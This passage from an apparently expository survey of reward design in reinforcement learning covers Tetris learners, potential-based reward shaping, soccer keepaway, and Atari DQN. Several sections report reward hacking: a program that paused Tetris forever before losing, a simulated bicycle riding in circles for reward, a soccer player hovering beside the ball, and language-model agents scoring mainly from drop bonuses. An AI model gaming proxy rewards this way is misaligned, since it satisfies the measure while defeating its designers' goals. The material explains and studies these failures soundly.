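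Szita and Lőrincz's best result, 350,000 lines, came from noise that shrank over time, but they had run each version only once. Thiery and Scherrer (2009), in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*, ran each version ten times. Without noise, the runs stalled at 100 to 3,000 lines. With constant noise, they all ended between 100,000 and 200,000. With shrinking noise, they ended anywhere from 5,000 to 250,000, so Szita and Lőrincz's single run was probably lucky.

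Better features helped about as much as better search. Szita and Lőrincz used the same features as Kakade and cleared about fifty times as many lines. Thiery and Scherrer applied Szita and Lőrincz's method to Dellacherie's six features and reached 17 million lines, roughly another fiftyfold gain and about three times what Dellacherie's own weights achieved. Adding two features, the number of rows with holes and the depth of the holes, doubled the score to 35 million.

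Whether the method counts as reinforcement learning depends partly on the definition. It learns by trial and error from a reward, and Sibert and colleagues call it reinforcement learning. Thiery and Scherrer class it as general-purpose optimisation because it uses only each game's total reward and never estimates future rewards.

### Why policies were easier to learn than values

The value-learning programs used a weighted sum of features as a value function, which has to predict how many more lines the program will clear. For a good player, that can be millions. Szita and Lőrincz's player used a weighted sum of the same features as a policy, which only has to rank the best placement first. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes every prediction ten times larger but doesn't change which placement is chosen.

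Suppose two placements lead to boards from which 1,000,000 and 990,000 more lines will be cleared. A function that rates the boards 500 and 400 is useless as a prediction but picks the right placement. One that rates them 985,000 and 988,000 is within 2 per cent on both but picks the wrong placement. The second function would score better in value learning, which is based on accuracy, whereas the first would score better in a search over policies.

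Ranking Tetris placements is also fairly easy. A piece typically has 17 possible placements. According to Algorta and Şimşek, earlier work by Şimşek and others found that only three usually remain after discarding every placement for which another is at least as good on all features and better on at least one. Any weights with the right signs would rule out the discarded placements, so the exact values matter only for choosing among the rest.

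Gabillon and colleagues suspected that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than their value functions. They tested the idea with a method that still learned a value function but no longer chose moves with it. They took a large set of boards and tried every possible placement of the current piece on each. After each placement, the current policy played a few more moves. The program counted the cleared lines and added the value function's estimate for the final board. This gave an estimated return Q(s, a) for each board s and placement a. The program then looked for the policy π with the smallest average loss, where the loss on one board is

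max Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s))

The first term is the estimate for the best placement and the second is the estimate for the policy's choice. If three placements have estimates of 5.0, 4.8 and 1.0, the difference is only 0.2 when the policy chooses the second placement, but 4.0 when it chooses the third. The program therefore prioritizes avoiding serious mistakes over getting every value right.

The new method searched for the policy's weights with a close relative of the cross-entropy method, but it could test new weights against the stored estimates. Cross-entropy has to play a whole new game for each setting, and good players' games last for millions of moves. The new method averaged 21 million lines after 256 million simulated moves, while cross-entropy averaged 20 million after 1.7 billion. A version without the value function reached 12 million, so the value function helped the policy search.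 A standard value-learning method cleared 2,500 lines, though with a much smaller budget of simulated moves.

The figure of 51 million comes from the best single policy in all the experiments, which the researchers then tested over 10,000 games. On average, the new method was more efficient than cross-entropy but did not score higher. It also benefited from training on boards taken from games by Thiery and Scherrer's already excellent player.

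An evaluation function can work well without closely resembling its designers' goals. The best policy gives holes a positive weight of 2.03, but it still avoids them because it subtracts 9.48 for each row that contains a hole and 6.32 for each column transition.

The experiments support the researchers' suspicion but don't fully explain it. In comments published by NeurIPS, the conference where the paper appeared, a reviewer accepted that the usual features suit value functions badly but objected that the paper did not explain why. Learning a policy was not enough by itself. Kakade's method also adjusted a policy directly, in small steps, and a similar method from 2012 reached only about 14,000 lines with the same features.

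Results from SZ-Tetris, a harder variant, suggest that the weighted sum was a large part of the problem. SZ-Tetris uses only the two zigzag pieces, so games are short. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) cites a published score of 294.8 lines for a network trained by temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon, and 232.0 for an evolved network. Both networks took small patches of the board as input instead of a few hand-picked features. The temporal-difference network used larger patches, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but its score shows that value learning can do well at a form of Tetris when the function is expressive enough.

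### What changes when the objective changes

Sibert and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to study how the goal affects play. They trained separate models to maximise points, lines cleared, level reached or number of four-line clears. Each game stopped after 506 pieces, the length of the longest game any player in their laboratory had completed.

The models trained on lines or level soon reached a plateau just under 100,000 points. Those trained on points or four-line clears took longer to improve and ended higher, but their scores were much more erratic. The 506-piece limit on game length probably explains the early plateau. At four cells each, those pieces can fill at most 202 rows, so a model that survives to the end has almost no more lines to gain. It can still earn many more points by clearing those lines four at a time.

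The models also weighted eroded cells differently, at +0.32 when trained on lines and −0.81 when trained on points. Sibert and colleagues interpret this as patience, since the model trained on points puts less emphasis on clearing lines immediately and can build towards a higher-scoring clear. That can't be the whole explanation, because a four-line clear has the highest eroded-cell count of any move and so incurs the largest penalty. Other features must outweigh that penalty whenever the model makes such a clear.

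They then compared the models' choices with 370,131 placements by 67 people. The models trained on points and on four-line clears matched the weakest player's placements about 43 per cent of the time and the three best players' about 65 per cent. Random choice would match about 5 per cent. The researchers had expected the models to match weaker players more closely, because experts plan several pieces ahead and the models consider only the current one.

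The length of the game can change how a model plays even when the objective stays the same. In *The tortoise wins only when the race is long*, Sibert and Gray report that the best model for long games played slowly and steadily, while the best model for short games took greater risks for greater rewards, as people tend to. Models trained on long games scored worse in short games than models trained on short ones. Losing early in a long game forfeits more future points, so caution is more useful there than in a short game.

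### The program that paused the game

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) described software that played Tetris and other Nintendo Entertainment System games without a hand-written objective. Murphy recorded himself playing a game briefly, and one program searched the console's 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory for locations whose values tended to rise as he played, such as the score, the level or the character's position. It assumed that raising those values meant winning. A second program then tried many sequences of button presses in an emulator, a software copy of the console that can return to any earlier moment, and kept those that raised the values most.

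This worked well in Super Mario Bros., where moving right is usually progress. In Tetris the program cleared no lines, and Murphy judged its placements "worse than random". He suspected that it counted the few points the game awards for placing a piece as progress, so it stacked pieces as fast as it could. Just before the last piece would have ended the game, the program pressed pause and never resumed.

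The rising memory values were a proxy objective for playing well, and the program satisfied the proxy in a way Murphy had not intended. The program did not use reinforcement learning. It searched for promising button presses as it played, with no reward from a designer and no trained policy. Murphy did not determine exactly why the paused game scored well. In Bubble Bobble, where the program also paused when it was in trouble, he thought a paused game probably looked like modest progress because values such as the position in the music kept rising.

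A more sensible reward might not have prevented the pause. With one point per line and no penalty for losing, a player certain to lose on the next move scores nothing more whether it pauses forever or plays on. A penalty for losing makes pausing the better choice. The research version avoids the problem by leaving out the pause button.

Points for placing pieces can still distort a score. *EvoViM* (2026) tests agents built on language models in an environment that awards two points for each row a piece drops at full speed and 100 for clearing a single line at level one. Three drops of 18 rows each therefore earn more than clearing a line. Two versions of the paper's agent earned only 9 and 12 per cent of their points by clearing lines, so most of their score did not reflect skill at Tetris.

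### Recent systems and human rules

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, was slow to succeed at Tetris. According to Algorta and Şimşek, no deep-learning program had learned to play well from the raw board by 2017, and the attempts they cite cleared a couple of hundred lines at most. Newer systems still rely on hand-designed features. *Bitboard version of Tetris AI* (2026) combines Dellacherie's and Thiery's features with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method for training neural-network policies.

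*PACT* (2026) uses a language model with a small set of extra trainable weights. The game engine lists the legal placements and calculates the holes, heights and cleared rows that would follow from each, looking two pieces ahead. The model then chooses a placement. Its reward is a score computed from these consequences, so in effect an evaluation function becomes the reward. Each placement earns its reward separately, which removes the problem of delayed credit. But it also means that the model learns to choose placements that score well under a formula instead of discovering what clears lines. The formula was good enough for the model to clear 19,975 lines in its training game, close to the maximum for the roughly 50,000 pieces it placed.

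*PACT* also tested the model in real time, with pieces that fall faster at every level. The model cleared more than 130 lines in six minutes and reached level 13 without losing. Top human players last far longer. Tedium (2024) describes a run of about 40 minutes in which Gibson, a player known as Blue Scuti, played until the game crashed.

No published study appears to have compared a learning system with top players under competition rules. Sibert and colleagues came closest, but they tested laboratory volunteers, and their models moved pieces instantly and had no time limit for choosing moves. The best volunteer averaged 174,000 points over four games. The second best averaged 93,000, slightly below the level at which the models rewarded for cleared lines stopped improving. One person scored 246,186 when pieces did not fall automatically.

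Algorta and Şimşek claim that existing programs fall far short of experts who play without time pressure, but they give no human score. The claim is hard to test for the number of lines cleared, because nobody could play long enough to clear 51 million lines. It is more plausible for the console's scoring, where a player has to plan for four-line clears. Algorta and Şimşek doubt that a weighted sum of features is the best choice for that scoring.

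## Shaping rewards in bicycle riding and simulated soccer, 1998 to 2005

A competent Tetris program clears a line every few pieces, so its rewards arrive often. But a beginner on a bicycle falls over long before it reaches a distant goal, and a beginner at soccer hardly ever scores. So researchers in the 1990s gave such learners shaping rewards, an idea they took from behavioural psychology. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) lists some early uses, including a robot that learned to press keys and a group of mobile robots that learned to forage. Two cases from the end of the decade, a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a soccer player that hovered beside the ball, became standard warnings about shaping. By 1999 researchers had also proved a theorem about which shaping rewards are safe.

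### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle with Sarsa(λ), a relative of TD(λ) that estimates the value of each action in each state. The first task was to balance, and the second was to balance while steering to a goal. In their first experiments on the second task, they rewarded the bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

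The bicycle collected reward by circling, much as the robot dog did by shuffling beside the ball. It spent about half of each lap heading towards the goal, which earned reward, and the other half heading away, which carried no penalty. It could therefore keep gaining reward without getting any nearer the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function had encouraged the circling, and they went on to solve the combined task.

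Learning to ride by trial and error was slow even when the reward was sound. In *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, Cook complained that one reinforcement-learning approach had needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride straight. Cook instead used a two-neuron network that could steer a bicycle towards a chosen goal.

The fault in the circling bicycle's reward is easier to see in a smaller problem. Klassen's slides on the 1999 theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), put the bicycle on a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the last step, into the goal, which gives 100. Rewards are not discounted, so the direct route from the far end has a return of −3 + 100 = 97.

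If the designer now adds 3 for each of the three ordinary steps forward, the direct route's return rises to 106. But a step forward then gains 2 while a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back returns the bicycle to where it was with a net gain of 1. Ten such loops before finishing raise the return to 116, and a thousand raise it to 1,106. Another loop always adds 1 to the return, so it is never best to finish.

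### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the shaping reward. Their remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and to pay the learner for changes in potential. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The designer can choose any function for Φ. In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now costs an extra 3:

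| Reward | Step forward | Step back | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| With 3 added for going forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| With potentials | +2 | −4 | −2 |

The bicycle gets as much encouragement to go forward as before, but the loop loses 2, exactly as it did in the original problem.

The factor γ in the formula matters when later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.8 and a bonus of 5 for each step closer, the robot dog did better by shuffling than by kicking. Replacing the bonus with a potential of −5 for each step between the dog and the ball removes this advantage. Stepping back from the ball then gives a reward of 0.8 × (−5) − 0 = −4. Stepping forward again gives 0.8 × 0 − (−5) = 5, which counts as 0.8 × 5 = 4 because it comes one move later. The shuffle earns nothing in total, and the kick still earns 10. If the designer left out γ and used the plain difference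 in potential as the reward, a dog one step from the ball could step forward for 5 and back for −5. The loss would count as only 4, so each round trip would produce a net gain of 1.

The proof that potentials leave the best policies unchanged takes only a few lines. Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards add the following to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

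The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. The two terms with Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and so on down the line. If the potential is zero once the game is over, all that remains is −Φ(s₀). (With discounting, the same holds for an episode that never ends, as long as the potentials stay within bounds, because the leftover term shrinks towards zero.) Therefore

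shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the starting state, Φ(s₀), is fixed before the learner acts, so shaping shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount. The best policy therefore remains best, and a policy within 2 points of it stays within 2 points. In Klassen's example, subtracting 9 from every potential makes the goal's potential zero without changing any shaping reward. The far end then has a potential of −9, which is why the direct route's return rises from 97 to 106.

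### Choosing a potential

The most helpful potential is the value function for perfect play. For the dog, that value is 10 at the ball, 8 one step away, 6.4 at two steps and 5.12 at three. From two steps away, a move forward earns 0.8 × 8 − 6.4 = 0, and a move backward earns 0.8 × 5.12 − 6.4 = −2.304. This penalty equals the drop in return, from 6.4 to 4.096, that the wasted first move caused in the earlier five-move episode. Every correct move earns 0 and every mistake brings an immediate penalty, so the dog no longer has to work out which of its moves mattered.

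A designer who knew this function would not need to train the dog, but a rough estimate can still help. Klassen describes two of the tests in the 1999 paper. In the first, an agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite corner and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random one otherwise. Since an attempted step makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress, a natural potential is minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8. On a 10-by-10 grid, the start is 18 steps from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. The researchers tried this potential and another half its size.

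In the second test, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

Φ = −(5 − n − 0.5) × t / 5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed for the whole trip. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The agent thus earns a bonus for every flag, and it cannot earn the same bonus twice because it cannot put a flag back.

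Shaping rewards that are not based on potentials can also work. Suppose each step in Klassen's row of positions carries a penalty of 2 instead of 1. With the bonus of 3 for going forward, each loop now has a total reward of -1, and the best policy is again to ride straight to the goal. The bonus is harmless here because of the larger penalty, so a designer who did not know the penalty could not rely on the bonus.

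Ng and colleagues call their condition necessary because, unless the designer knows more about the problem, any reward change that does not come from a potential may make a worse policy look best. The exceptions are multiplying all rewards by a positive constant and adding a constant to them. For one fully known task, more changes are safe, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises them all.

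### Limits, and a test on a running robot

The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the policies that are optimal under the original reward, so the designer still has to get that reward right. For example, adding potentials to a chess program's reward for captures would not stop it from taking pieces and losing the game.

Nor does the theorem promise fast learning. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, cite a result by Wiewiora from 2003 that helps to explain why. Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with different estimates. Take a learner with a table of values Q′(s, a) like the robot dog's. After a move with reward r, it corrects the entry in proportion to the error

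r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

A second learner gets no shaping reward, but each entry in its table starts higher by the potential of the state, so that Q(s, a) = Q′(s, a) + Φ(s). Substituting this into the expression gives

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is the second learner's own error. If both make the same moves, they make the same corrections. They also choose alike, provided they choose by comparing the entries for one state, because Φ(s) raises all of those entries equally. A potential is therefore a first guess at the value function. A good guess saves the learner time, whereas a bad one, such as a potential that rises as the dog walks away from the ball, is something it has to unlearn.

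Most early tests of potentials used grids and other small problems. In 2023 Jeon and colleagues tried them on a simulated humanoid robot that learned to run at commanded speeds. They compared a basic reward alone with two forms of shaping, both meant to encourage an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and a regular arrangement of the leg joints. Direct shaping, the usual form in robotics, rewarded the robot at every step for good posture. Potential-based shaping used the same measures as potentials, so it rewarded only improvements in posture. They trained ten times with each version and scored all three on the basic reward.

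With potential-based shaping, the robot learned only slightly faster and its final performance was only slightly higher, but its results were more consistent. The variance between its ten runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the basic reward. Potential-based shaping was also much easier to tune, because it kept working over a much wider range when the researchers varied each shaping weight from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With large weights, direct shaping made the robot favour good posture over running. A reward for staying upright was especially harmful, since a runner's torso sways and leans into turns. Even at normal weights, the robot with direct shaping ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the robot with potential-based shaping ran at 0.639.

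Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the discount factor in the potential formula, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 elsewhere, which technically gives up the theorem's guarantee. The guarantee also applies to the best possible policy, which a neural network may never reach. With the basic reward alone, the robot ran with its legs turned inward, probably because this helped it avoid falls early in training. It kept this gait even though it then tended to fall in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait. A true potential could not have done so if turned-in legs had been optimal, so the unshaped learner had probably got stuck on a mediocre solution.

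### The player that vibrated beside the ball

The soccer story is less certain. In the usual version, the designers of a soccer-playing program rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession is useful in soccer. The player learned to stay next to the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as possible. Later writers usually credit the case to David Andre and Astro Teller, based on a paper by Ng and colleagues that, according to its abstract, explains some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping.

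The story of the vibrating player is second-hand. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) describe the team they entered in RoboCup-98, an international robot-soccer competition, but do not mention such a player. The story is therefore weaker evidence than the bicycle case, which Randløv and Alstrøm observed in their own experiment.

The mechanism is still plausible. If a touch added 0.01 to the reward and a goal added 1, a player that touched the ball a hundred times would do as well as one that scored. The player could keep collecting reward by touching the ball, losing contact and touching it again, like stepping forward and back along Klassen's row. A potential for being in contact with the ball would remove this gain, because losing contact would subtract the reward that gaining it had added.

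### Team Darwin United

Andre and Teller's paper describes a different way to reward contact with the ball safely. They wanted to refute the claim by the soccer researchers Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso that it was futile to learn intelligent play directly from the simulator's basic commands. Andre and Teller used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by keeping the better ones, mutating them and exchanging parts between them. Like the cross-entropy method in Tetris, it uses only an overall score for each candidate.

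Each candidate was a team of eleven programs, one per player. Every tenth of a second, each program chose to turn, dash or kick. The players on a team shared eight subroutines. The ability to run to the ball and kick it evolved very slowly, so Andre and Teller spent about two hours writing crude subroutines for such skills and let evolution modify them.

A team's score for a game, its *fitness*, combined six components. Lower was better.

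| Component | How a player improves its score | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the ball | Moves and sees the ball closer than it was at the start | 1/1000 |
| Kicking | Kicks the ball when it is within reach | 1/100 |
| Sides | Keeps the ball out of its own half | 1/10 |
| Being "alive" | Turns and runs forward at least once | 0.1 to 1 |
| Goals | 1 point for each goal its team scores | 1 to 10 |
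| Result | 10 points for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a loss | 10 to 40 |

Andre and Teller chose the scales so that each component outweighed all the earlier ones combined. A player that kicked the ball at every opportunity could improve its score by only about a hundredth of a point, while a goal was worth a whole point. Hovering beside the ball might help a team that could not yet score, but would be almost worthless once the team could. The ordering would fail only in very high-scoring games, since a team that lost but scored ten goals would have the same score as one that drew 0–0. Potentials cancel the reward for repeated touches, whereas this scheme keeps it much smaller than the reward for a goal.

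The opponents also became harder as a team improved. A team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds, then against stationary players that only kicked the ball upfield, and then against the 1997 champions from Humboldt University. If it scored against the champions, it then played three games against other successful candidates. Teams that failed early skipped the remaining games, which saved computing time, and received the worst possible fitness for them.

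At RoboCup-98 the evolved team won one game, drew one and lost one, and 17 teams finished above it. Andre and Teller describe this as the middle of the pack. The team drew with the winner of its group, helped by an offside trap it had evolved in games against the 1997 champions. The result is respectable for programs that humans had barely designed, but it only partly refutes Stone and Veloso, since evolution had needed those starter subroutines. Stone and other colleagues later wrote that the team had some successful individual skills but little collaborative play.

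### Keepaway: possession as the whole reward

Stone kept hand-written skills and used learning only to choose when to apply them. *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup-Soccer Keepaway* (Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann, 2005) applied this approach to keepaway, a practice game in which one side, the keepers, tries to keep the ball from the other, the takers. In the basic version, three keepers face two takers in a square 20 metres wide. The episode ends when a taker wins the ball or the ball leaves the square.

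The keepers receive a reward of 1 for every time step, a tenth of a second, in which they keep possession. With no discounting, the return is the length of the episode in time steps, so if they lose the ball after 10 seconds, the return is 100. Because they receive a reward at every step until they lose the ball, beginners can learn from it without shaping.

Only the keeper with the ball makes a learned decision. It can hold the ball, pass to the nearer teammate or pass to the farther one. Hand-written routines carry out the pass, intercept the ball and move the other keepers into open space. The takers follow fixed rules, and when there are only two, both go straight for the ball.

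Each keeper learns separately with Sarsa(λ), using 13 distances and angles that describe the players' positions. The keeper divides the range of each measurement into overlapping intervals and gives each interval an adjustable weight. It estimates an action's value by adding the weights of the intervals that contain the current measurements. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but chooses at random 1 per cent of the time.

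Stone and colleagues ran the game first with complete and exact vision and then with the simulator's normal vision, which covers only 90 degrees and gets less precise with distance. The table shows the average number of seconds the keepers held the ball.

| Keepers' policy | Complete vision | Normal vision |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Random choice | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Hand-coded, untuned | 5.6 | 8.2 |
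| Hand-coded, tuned | – | 9.6 |
| Learned | about 15 | 9.6 to 11.1 |

With complete vision, the learners easily beat every other policy. The normal-vision results are more informative because the comparison is fairer. They used a new hand-coded policy that held the ball until a taker came within 4 metres, then passed to the most open teammate if that player was open enough. A student tuned its two settings by trying about 30 combinations. The learned policies matched or slightly exceeded the tuned policy after about 25 hours of simulated play, which is only some thousands of episodes.

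The advantage also depended on the size of the square:

| Square | Hand-coded, tuned (seconds) | Learned (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 m | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| 25 × 25 m | 15.4 | 14.8 |
| 20 × 20 m | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| 15 × 15 m | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| 10 × 10 m | 2.7 | 3.7 |

On a large field, the hand-coded keepers were good at the obvious plan of waiting for both takers to come close and then passing to the teammate left open. On a small field, they passed too often and missed. The learners found a safer plan there. The keeper with the ball waited until the takers had almost reached it, then spun around and passed towards its two teammates, who tended to stand close together on the far side. If one missed the ball, the other could usually get it.

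The keepers learned as well from the five measurements that the hand-coded policy used as from the original 13, but when Stone and colleagues added two random numbers to the 13, some runs failed badly and never recovered. Learning time roughly doubled with each increase in team size, from about 15 hours with three keepers to 30 with four and 70 with five.

Rewarding possession is much safer than rewarding contact with the ball. A keeper that only holds the ball soon loses it to the takers, which ends the episode, and this is why always holding scored poorly. But this safety depends on the opponents. If the takers never challenged for the ball, the keepers could collect reward forever by standing still.

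Possession is also an incomplete proxy for playing soccer because it leaves out scoring. Keepers never shoot, so a team that only kept the ball for a whole match would draw 0–0. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that keepers also don't have to balance attack against defence. They play in a small area with few players. The skills still carry over to some extent. A team that finished third in the RoboCup-2000 simulator league included an 11-against-11 version of keepaway, though its designers had written it by hand. Learning to play whole matches, and playing them with physical robots, came later.

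### Shaping several learners at once

The theorem about potentials applies to a single learner in a fixed world. On a team, the best action for one player depends on what the others do, so there may be no single best policy to preserve. The usual substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged, even when the players' interests partly conflict.

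This guarantee is limited, because a game can have several equilibria and some are better than others. Two takers might win the ball in 20 seconds if both follow plan A, in 30 if both follow plan B, and in 40 if they follow different plans. Both shared plans are equilibria, since a taker that switches alone raises the time to 40 seconds. Shaping cannot remove either equilibrium, but it can affect which one the learners reach.

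Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011), in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, tested reward shaping on takers as they learned to play. One shaping reward encouraged the takers to spread out, another encouraged one taker to tackle while the others marked opponents, and a third combined the two. On a square 50 metres wide, takers trained with shaping settled on a stable way of playing sooner than those trained without it. With three takers against four keepers, their final performance also improved. Devlin and colleagues published results chosen to illustrate the benefits of shaping, and they warn that a misleading shaping reward could equally leave the team worse off in the end.

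## Atari and other arcade games from 2013 on: the score as the reward

Researchers designed the rewards for the keepaway players and the simulated bicycle. Arcade games already have a score, and using it as the reward lets researchers apply one learning program to dozens of games.

### The deep Q-network

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, a DeepMind program that learned seven Atari games from the screen image and the score. It uses Q-learning, the same rule as the robot dog, but with a neural network in place of the table. The network receives the last four frames it has sampled, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Each frame is shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The network's output for each joystick action a is Q(s, a), an estimate of the return from taking that action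 in situation s.

After a move that earns reward r and leads to situation s′, the target for the estimate is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, a))². Suppose γ is 0.99, knocking out a brick in Breakout has just earned a reward of 1, and the best action in the next situation has an estimated value of 16. The target y is then 1 + 0.99 × 16 = 16.84. If the network's estimate was 15, the program changes each weight slightly in the direction that raises the estimate. The value of 16 comes from an older copy of the network because otherwise each correction would also move the target.

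Earlier researchers had shown that Q-learning with neural networks could be unstable, with estimates that grew without limit. DQN's main remedy was *experience replay*. The program stored its last million steps, each recorded as a situation, action, reward and next situation, and trained on random batches of 32. Successive steps look almost alike, so a network that trained on them in order would keep adapting to whatever was on the screen. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a policy that currently favors moving left, so that its latest experience comes mostly from the left of the screen. Training on that experience can reinforce the tendency or make the estimates diverge. Random batches mix in experience from older policies, and the program can use each step many times. Google Research reports that performance fell severely when DeepMind later switched replay off.

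Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with the best earlier learning methods and with an expert who had played each game for about two hours. The last column below gives human-normalised scores calculated from their results.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
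| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The program did best in the two bat-and-ball games, where quick, accurate reactions help a lot. Mnih and colleagues suggest that it did badly in the last three games because those games require long-term strategies. They describe its Beam Rider result as close to human performance, which seems generous, since its score was about halfway between the random player's and the expert's.

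In 2015 DeepMind extended the test to 49 games, using the same network and settings for all of them. DQN beat the earlier learning methods in 43 games, and in more than half of the 49 it reached over 75 per cent of the level of a professional games tester. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out.

### Clipped rewards in Ms. Pac-Man

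Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on a simplified version of the score, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and leaving zeros unchanged. This *reward clipping* kept corrections similar in size across games, so one learning rate could work for all of them. They acknowledged that it could also hurt performance, because the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one. Clipping is neither a potential-based change nor a simple rescaling, so the theorem about safe shaping doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

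In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers through a maze, eats pellets and avoids four ghosts. A power pellet turns the ghosts blue for a short time, and the player can then eat them. A pellet is worth 10 points. The first blue ghost is worth 200, and each further one is worth twice as much as the last. Suppose the ghosts stay blue just long enough for the player either to catch all four or to eat 12 pellets in another part of the maze. Ignoring discounting, the two plans compare as follows:

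| Plan | Points in the game | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chase the four ghosts | 200 + 400 + 800 + 1,600 = 3,000 | 4 |
| Eat 12 pellets | 12 × 10 = 120 | 12 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, chasing the ghosts earns 25 times as many points as eating pellets, but eating pellets earns three times as much clipped reward. A learner with clipped rewards would also choose two pellets, worth 20 points together, over a banana worth 5,000. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where every reward is already 1 or −1.

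DQN scored 2,311 in Ms. Pac-Man, against 15,693 for the human tester. Reward clipping was probably only part of the problem. A later method called Pop-Art removed the clipping and instead rescaled the learning targets automatically during training. It scored 4,964, compared with 3,210 for double DQN, the method it extended, but this was still less than a third of the tester's score.

### Splitting the reward

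van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, blamed the value function. Ms. Pac-Man has more than 150 objects and about 10⁷⁷ possible situations, and they argued that no network could easily learn to predict the return from all of them. Their program, HRA, divided the reward into parts, one for each pellet, fruit, ghost and blue ghost. Microsoft's *Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) Achieving super-human performance on Ms. Pac-Man* puts the number at about 160 per maze. A separate small learner estimated how each move would affect the reward from a single object. The program added up the estimates for each move and chose the move with the highest total.

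Such totals can be too high. For example, two fruits worth 10 each may lie on opposite sides of a player who has time to reach only one. If each learner estimates the reward for going straight to its own fruit, the estimates add up to 20, although no policy can collect more than 10. HRA's learners instead estimated what a player moving at random would collect on average. These estimates add up correctly, because the average total under random play is the sum of the averages for each fruit. A policy built on them may not be the best one, but it works well in mazes, where a random walk reaches near objects more often than distant ones.

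HRA averaged 25,304 points from the usual start, compared with 15,693 for humans, and 23,770 when games began at random points taken from human play, compared with 15,375 for humans. The program received the positions of the objects instead of raw pixels, which gave it some help. But when the researchers gave the same information to A3C, a standard deep-learning method, A3C's score rose only from 2,168 to 2,423, so the information alone explains little of HRA's advantage.

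Van Seijen and colleagues also added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost. An early version's score rose to about 10,000 points and then fell. When only a few pellets remained, the expected ghost penalty outweighed their value, so the better the program learned to predict ghosts, the less often it finished a level. The researchers fixed this by scaling the combined estimates for the point-scoring objects to between 0 and 1 and reducing the penalty to 10.

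A further version reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can show before the counter returns to zero. It memorised every sequence of moves that completed a level without losing a life and replayed it when the same level came up again. This worked because the game is deterministic and every game started identically. Evaluators normally vary the start by making the program wait for a random time, but Ms. Pac-Man begins with a pause longer than that wait. The score of 25,304 is therefore better evidence of what HRA learned. It is 162 per cent on the human-normalised scale, but only 9 per cent of the human record of 266,330 that van Seijen and colleagues cite.

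### Montezuma's Revenge

Ms. Pac-Man gives points every few steps, but in Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the player earns nothing until they have climbed down several ladders, jumped over a rolling skull and reached a key. A random player almost never gets that far, and DQN scored zero on the game.

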